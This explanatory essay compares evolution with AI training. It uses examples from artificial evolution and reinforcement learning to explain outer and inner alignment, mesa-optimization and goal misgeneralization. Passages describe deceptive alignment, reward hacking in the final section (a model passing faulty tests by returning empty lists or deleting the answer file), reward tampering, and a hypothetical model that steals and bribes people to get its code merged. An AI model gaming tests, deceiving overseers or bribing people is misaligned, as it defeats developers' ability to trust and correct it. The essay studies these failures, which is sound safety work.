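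Developers train current AI systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network in the direction that improves its score. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a similar result from this process: preferences that fit the training but lead to different behavior once the AI has new options. This version of the argument doesn't require a faulty score, and human appetites are the right kind of evidence for it. It also reverses Yudkowsky's 2001 prediction that the chess player's goals would reduce to exactly what the tournament rewarded.

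The philosopher William MacAskill objected to the analogy in a review soon after the book came out. He argued that evolution wasn't trying to produce creatures that would go on maximizing their fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas AI developers will be trying to do the equivalent. This is a strong objection, because nobody chose the conditions of human evolution with the future in mind. For example, nobody exposed early humans to sucralose and selected the ones who disliked it. Developers can deliberately vary the training conditions, and the shield-collecting agent did improve when its training episodes became longer.

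MacAskill's objection makes the human example less alarming as a forecast, but developers may still fail. Yudkowsky doubted in 2001 that any set of tests could be as varied as the world, and Shah and colleagues think that nobody can anticipate every relevant change. The remaining dispute is over how much of the gap deliberate effort can close.

Animal breeding may be a closer parallel to AI training than natural selection is, because a breeder can inspect the results and change the method. Muir did this successfully with his hens, but he could see that something was wrong because birds were dying in their cages. If an AI's goal differs from the intended one only in new conditions, nothing would look wrong during training, so developers would have to test for conditions they have not yet met.

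## Outer and inner alignment: how well the later terms fit

Before 2019, writers had no agreed names for the gap between what an experimenter wants and what a search rewards, or for the gap between what the search rewards and what the resulting system pursues. Hubinger and colleagues called the problem of closing the first gap outer alignment and the problem of closing the second inner alignment. They were writing about machine learning, and their terms fit artificial evolution unevenly. Fitness exploitation is almost exactly a failure of outer alignment, but many creatures with a misdirected evolved preference do not qualify as failures of inner alignment.

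### The definitions of 2019

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition concerns how a system works inside, so good results alone do not make it an optimizer. Training counts as an optimizer because it searches through the possible settings of a network. The researchers call this outer search the base optimizer and its criterion for choosing between systems the base objective.

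Sometimes the base optimizer finds a system that is itself an optimizer. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls such a system a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", and calls the criterion it uses to choose between its outputs the mesa-objective. Unlike the base objective, which programmers choose, the mesa-objective is not written by anyone.

The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the programmers' intended goal and the base objective. The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. Two equations show why the second gap can survive training:

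θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the numbers that define a network, and π_θ is its policy, the rule by which it acts. In the first line, training picks the network whose policy scores best on the base objective, O_base. In the second, the network adopts the policy that scores best on its own objective, O_mesa. Because O_mesa does not appear in the first line, training can influence it only through the behaviour it produces. Hubinger and colleagues allow O_base to be a fitness function, so the equations also cover an evolutionary run.

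Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution to illustrate the terms. To a first approximation, evolution's base objective is inclusive genetic fitness, which counts an individual's own reproduction and its effect on the reproduction of relatives. Plants carry out responses that selection has already fixed, whereas human brains search for plans, including plans for things that selection never tested, such as computers. Few people care how common their genes are, and deciding not to have children can serve a person's own objective while scoring badly on evolution's. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call this an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. One case can show that a search may produce an optimizer with a different objective, but not how often this happens.

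### Fitness exploitation as an outer failure

For Sims's falling towers, the base objective was average ground velocity and the intended goal was walking. The failure comes entirely from the mismatch between the two, so it is an outer alignment failure. The twitching swimmers and the sorting program that returned an empty list are also outer failures, because the base objective is whatever criterion the search actually used, including any bugs in the simulator or the tests.

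The two terms still differ slightly, because outer misalignment is a property of a scoring rule and fitness exploitation is an outcome of a run. Krčah's first measure of jumping had the same flaw in all his runs, but most runs produced creatures that jumped, and only an occasional run produced a tower that exploited the flaw.

The outer problem does not arise for natural selection, which has no intended task, unless a writer supplies one.

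### An inner failure needs an optimizer

Only an optimizer can have a mesa-objective, so an agent that performs no search cannot fail at inner alignment in the 2019 sense. If a mayfly flies towards polarized light by reflex, laying its eggs on asphalt is not an inner alignment failure, however competently it does so. The forager that rates squares by smell and light does count as an optimizer, though barely, because it compares two neighbouring squares and steps to the one with the higher rating.

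Ackley and Littman's agents are harder to classify. Their action network produces a move without comparing alternatives, so no search takes place at that moment. But Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers, and these agents learn throughout their lives, using the inherited evaluation network as the standard. On that reading, the evaluation is a mesa-objective. The experimenters programmed the search, in the form of the learning rule, and left only the standard to evolve. Hubinger and colleagues call a similar arrangement "hard-coded optimization", in which a system learns the objective for a search supplied by its programmers.

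One of their subtler categories, "suboptimality alignment", fits an agent that Batali and Grundy evolved. The term describes a system with the wrong objective that does well because it makes mistakes. Their example is a cleaning robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist and believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. It cleans well until it learns otherwise. Batali and Grundy's agent would likewise have done worse with accurate predictions, because its evaluator suited its poor ones. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the same point about agents that plan. If the standard they plan by is biased, a better model of the world can make them pursue the wrong goal more competently.

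The 2019 definition requires an internal search, which makes it precise but hard to apply. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that no general, exact definition of an optimizer exists and that researchers can see little of what happens inside a neural network. Someone who watches a trained agent head for the wrong thing usually cannot tell whether it is running an internal search.

### Goal misgeneralization without a search

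Later researchers avoided this difficulty by defining the failure by how the agent behaves. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines it as occurring when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward.

They make "appears to optimize" precise by comparing two explanations of the agent's path τ. In the first, the system is an agent with some goal, and p_agt(τ) is the probability of the path averaged over possible goals. In the second, the system is a device that responds to what it currently observes by a fixed rule, and p_dev(τ) is the probability of the path averaged over possible rules. An agent's goal has misgeneralized if the agent gets low reward and, on average, p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ).

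They tried this on artificial paths through a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Some paths led efficiently to the square where the goal used to be. The negative logarithm of the probability, which is lower for a better explanation, was 14.1 for the agent and 30 for the device, so the agent explanation was much better. Other paths were random until they met a memorized route. For those, the figures were 72 for the agent and 69 for the device, and the probability that an agent had produced them was only about 7%. The researchers built these paths to be clear examples, and they concede that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

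Shah and colleagues also require that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new conditions, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to perform the task well. A forager that has lost its sense of smell and goes to the lamp would not meet this requirement, and they would call that a capability failure.

The behavioural definition covers some systems that hardly seem to have goals. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) describe a test of the language model Gopher. They showed it ten worked examples of arithmetic expressions, each with two unknown values that it had to ask about. When they gave it an expression with no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. They describe its goal as asking at least one question, but a habit of following the format of the examples would explain the result just as well.

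A toy example from Shah and colleagues also satisfies the stricter definition. An assistant watches Alice choose flights, looks for a set of weights that explains her choices, and then books whichever flight scores highest on those weights. Alice has twice picked a non-stop night flight over two flights with a stop. Her true preferences are described by weights of −1 for cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night, but the assistant settles on weights of 1, −5 and 2, which explain the same choices. Suppose she now chooses between two non-stop flights, a daytime one that costs 5 units and a night one that costs 9. They score −5 and −12 on her weights but 5 and 11 on the assistant's, so it books the expensive night flight. Like the forager, the assistant contains an explicit standard and uses it to search.

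| Case | Inner failure in the 2019 sense | Goal misgeneralization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sims's falling tower | No, since it has no objective | No, since it failed in the original trials |
| Thompson's circuit when heated | No | No, it lost some competence |
| Mayfly that lays eggs on a road | Only if it searches, which is doubtful | Yes, if one extends the term to natural selection |
| Forager, scored on food, that goes to the lamp | Yes, barely | Yes |
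| Trained agent that keeps collecting shields | Unknown without looking inside | Yes |

Researchers disagree about how mesa-optimization relates to goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues treat mesa-optimization as the type of goal misgeneralization in which the learned system searches using an explicit objective. Langosco and colleagues consider the two distinct, partly because a mesa-optimizer could have the correct objective and still pursue it by unwanted means. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also treats them as distinct. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* takes a middle position with the concept of "internally-represented goals", which includes learned reward models and less explicit representations that serve the same function. This concept is closest to the inner goals of evolved agents, because it requires a representation inside the agent but not an explicit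 search.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration of goal misgeneralization uses CoinRun, a simple video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not seen. The player starts at the far left, avoids obstacles and collects a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the player collects the coin, dies or has taken 1,000 steps.

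Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 such levels, with 10 points for each coin. They then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. During training, "collect the coin" and "go right" had always earned the same reward.

The goal "go to the wall at the end" would also have fitted the training, so the researchers tested the agent with an end wall it could pass through. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there.

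The agent in this experiment had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward to expect and guided the actor's training. This resembles Ackley and Littman's division between an action network and an evaluation network, except that training also shaped the critic. On 950 images, the critic gave much higher values near the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. It gave its highest values to the position just before the wall, but when the wall was made passable, the actor kept running. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour in that test. An evolved evaluation network can mislead in the same way once an agent's habits no longer depend on it.

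When even 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent was much more likely to pursue the coin in the tests. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten training runs and got the same basic failure. Their agent earned almost as much when they made the coin invisible, so it had probably been hitting most of its coins by accident. Agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them throughout the level.

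Later work shows why the raw success rate can mislead. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the ordinary way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may reflect only that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The same paper describes a training method called ACE, which let an agent keep learning in the new levels without information about reward. That agent turned back for a coin in a situation where the ordinary agent got stuck, so more varied scoring may not be the only way to correct a goal.

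Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments add two qualifications to the idea that a wrong goal can survive when it scores as well as the intended one. One agent had always found cheese in the upper right corner. When the researchers scattered the cheese over a small area around the corner during training, the agent still relied on location until the area was quite large. So a substitute can persist even when it is slightly worse than the intended goal. Another agent, trained to find a yellow line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked its way. The reward had never favoured colour over shape, so something about the network or its training must have produced the preference.

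### Was contraception an outer failure?

*“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, a LessWrong post, challenges the classification. It argues that if a system does badly after conditions change, the objective fitted to the old conditions was wrong all along.

Let F_T(x) be candidate x's average score over the training conditions T. Suppose training produces x, and x later behaves badly. If x has the highest possible F_T, the objective and conditions together gave the highest possible score to an unwanted candidate, which the author calls an outer failure. Otherwise, the search did not find a candidate with a higher F_T. An inner failure can occur only in this second case, as a result of imperfect optimization.

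He applies this to two human behaviours. He calls contraception an outer failure. Before the contraceptive pill existed, wanting contraception did not reduce anyone's reproductive success, so selection did not act against the desire. The failure comes from the difference between fitness in the ancestral environment and fitness in the modern one. Masturbation was always possible. He supposes that it wasted a little reproductive effort, but too little for selection to eliminate it quickly, so he counts it as an inner failure. His clearest example of an inner failure is a gene that biases which of a parent's two variants the offspring inherit. Such a gene can spread even if it slightly harms the organisms that carry it.

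Under this scheme, the forager that walks to the lamp is an outer failure, because it scored perfectly in the original trials. Thompson's circuit would be one too, since the author says the same of a virus that thrives among one island's rodents but fails on the mainland. One of Batali and Grundy's small-world agents is a rare example of an inner failure, because its evaluator's errors lowered its score in the same world where it had evolved.

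In the comments, a critic objected that training conditions never match later conditions exactly, so nearly every failure after training would count as an outer alignment failure. The author replied that the conditions need not match, because a training method only has to cope with the kinds of change that matter. He thought some methods might do this.

Evan Hubinger, the 2019 paper's first author, replied that outer alignment concerns only the objective function, which should be judged over all situations, not just the training data. By that standard, "food eaten" is a good objective for the forager wherever the experimenter puts the lamp. The lamp-seeker scores nothing on it in the separated trial, so the fault is in inner alignment. Another commenter thought it impractical to judge an objective in every possible situation. He preferred to call a system outer aligned if its reward encourages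 good behaviour in training, and inner aligned if the system then behaves well in use.

The dispute matters most for deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer understands the base objective and satisfies it during training only to protect a different goal of its own. If the deception earns a perfect score, the post's author must call it an outer failure, while Hubinger always classes deception as an inner one. Neither side can use Ofria's digital organisms as an example of deceptive alignment, since nothing suggests that the organisms understood the filter.

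The author later added an update accepting that the others' definitions made reasonable distinctions, though he found the names misleading. He restated his argument as the claim that outer alignment, no generalization error and full optimization together guarantee an aligned system. He still held that an inner optimizer is a separate problem only to the extent that it exploits flaws in the search. Hubinger conceded that people, himself included, had been using the 2019 terms for systems that might not be optimizers, which had caused some of the confusion.

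The author is right that a system can fail in new conditions without containing an optimizer. But his original scheme groups the lamp-seeker with Krčah's towers, even though the lamp-seeker needs more varied trials and the towers needed a new measure. Only the towers failed in the original trials. The masturbation example also depends on an uncertain fact about biology. If the behaviour did not lower early humans' fitness, it was tied with the alternatives and would no longer count as an inner failure under the author's own argument.

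### Is genetic fitness a target?

Everyone in that exchange assumed that evolution has an objective. Some critics of the comparison with AI deny this. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) examines four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that each can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. This would explain why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

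The critics argue that selection never had a single target, so people cannot have abandoned it. Selection favours particular traits at particular times. It may favour bacteria that produce a toxin and later, once the toxin does them more harm than good, favour bacteria that don't. On this view, "maximize fitness" is only shorthand for whatever was spreading at the time. Most of the drives that selection did favour in people are still at work, and most people still want food, company, sex and children.

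Defenders of the comparison reply that the favoured traits do not change arbitrarily. Dark moths spread where dark wings help them survive and breed, and pale moths spread where pale wings do. Survival and reproduction are therefore a better description of what selection favours than either colour is. Similarly, a program that learns Go by playing against improving opponents may earn rewards for a tactic at first and lose with it later, even though the reward was always for winning. The critics answer that the program's training pushes it consistently towards winning positions, while selection gave people a mixture of motives and never made having descendants their only aim.

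A better reply is that the basic argument does not depend on evolution having a single target. The human taste for energy-rich food shows that the reason a drive evolved does not control what the drive leads to later, and the critics can accept that much. Their objection has more force against the stronger claim that humans have departed so far from evolution's objective that we should expect an AI to become unrecognizable in the same way, because such a departure can only be measured from a definite objective.

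The objection mostly disappears in artificial evolution when the experimenter has written down a fitness function. If fitness is the number of ones in a string, the computer calculates that number before it picks any parents, and the rule is the same in every generation. The scoring rule was also fixed in Sims's contests for a cube, although a good strategy depended on the opponent. Batali and Grundy's scores were fixed too, so a weak correlation between an agent's ratings and those scores is a real mismatch between two well-defined quantities.

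The objection applies in full to Ackley and Littman's world, because nothing there computes a score. One can fully describe a failure in such a world without mentioning an objective. If plants became poisonous, for example, one could say that a taste for plants used to keep the agents alive and now kills them.

Even a written rule shapes behavior only through the trials that take place. The CoinRun agent had earned its rewards by running right, and it kept running right. Someone who had only watched its training would probably have predicted this better than someone who had only read that the reward was for collecting coins.

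### Evolution compared with gradient training

Gradient descent and genetic algorithms are both local searches, which improve a system through small changes. Both also evaluate the system mainly by its behaviour, so neither can distinguish between two goals that have always produced the same actions. They differ in what they change and how often.

| | Natural evolution | Ackley and Littman's evolution | Gradient training |
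| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What changes | DNA, which shapes the brain indirectly | A genome that sets the network's starting weights | The weights themselves |
| When it changes | When organisms reproduce | When agents reproduce | After each small batch of data |
| Learning afterwards | Yes, in animals that can learn | Yes, guided by an inherited evaluator | Often none, though some models learn from their prompts |

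Hubinger and colleagues call DNA an information funnel in natural evolution, because a short genome has to describe a complicated brain. This creates pressure for compact solutions. They suggest that the pressure may favour optimizers, since instructions for finding good actions can be shorter than a list of them. The same pressure may also favour simple substitutes for fitness. A person who cared directly about spreading genes would need an inborn understanding of DNA, but people can feel pain and taste food without one. A child who valued only spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later.

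Gradient descent sets the weights directly, so it has no such funnel. Artificial evolution need not have one either, because experimenters choose the encoding. Ackley and Littman's genomes, for example, also specified weights.

Langosco and colleagues' published settings imply about 290,000 updates to a single network over 200 million steps of play, each adjusting the weights in a direction calculated to improve the result. Thompson's run had only 5,000 generations, and each candidate received one number at the end of its test, with no indication of which of its 1,800 bits had helped. Gradient training can therefore be much more precise in removing a flaw that lowers reward. That precision does not help with a flaw that doesn't lower reward in training, such as a preference for running right when the coin is always on the right.

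Evolution and gradient training also resolve ties between goals differently. In a population, several tied goals can coexist for generations, and which one spreads depends on chance. Gradient training usually produces one network, whose goal depends on its random starting weights and on what that kind of network learns most easily. Langosco and colleagues expect gradient training to favour substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal or that give feedback more often. The second preference resembles that of the evolved forager, which follows smell because its score gives it no guidance until it reaches the food.

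Learning during life makes it harder to say which part of evolution corresponds to training. If we compare training with evolution as a whole, the inherited evaluator corresponds to a goal that the trained system has acquired, and a bad evaluator is an inner failure. If we compare training with an agent's lifetime of learning, the evaluator corresponds to the reward function, which developers supply in AI. A bad evaluator then resembles a badly written reward, which is an outer failure, and any inner failure is a mismatch between the evaluator and the habits it trains.

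The first comparison suits the CoinRun agent, whose weights did not change during most of the tests. The second suits Ackley and Littman's agents better if the question is how they learned to move around their world. The same evolved network can therefore illustrate either failure, so a writer who uses one as an analogy should say which comparison they mean.

### When the score becomes the goal

Early humans could not sense their genes, and the forager never senses its score. But the two failures can combine in a model that can read the tests it has to pass, or descriptions of how developers train such models.

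Suppose a model trains on many programming tasks with faulty tests. It earns full marks on one task by returning an empty list and on another by deleting the file of answers. These tricks have little in common except that they raise the score. Raising the score then predicts reward better than doing what the programmer wanted, and the model may come to pursue a higher score as its goal. Its mesa-objective would then match the base objective, so inner alignment would have succeeded in the 2019 sense. But the model would now look for faults in tests it has never seen, which the sorting patch that GenProg evolved could not do.

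A model could also learn to pursue approval when the training feedback is correct. Shah and colleagues imagine a model that writes changes to software, and people merge the good ones into a project. The model's goal is to have people click the "merge" button. For a long time, the best way to do this is to write useful code. Later, the model finds that it can steal money and bribe people to click. Shah and colleagues consider the details quite implausible but know of no technical reason that rules out such an outcome.

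*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly treats reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that determines its reward, as a kind of goal misgeneralization. Better tests would remove the known exploits from the programming example, but they might not change the goal of a model that already pursued the score, because doing the task is the best way to get a high score on a sound test.
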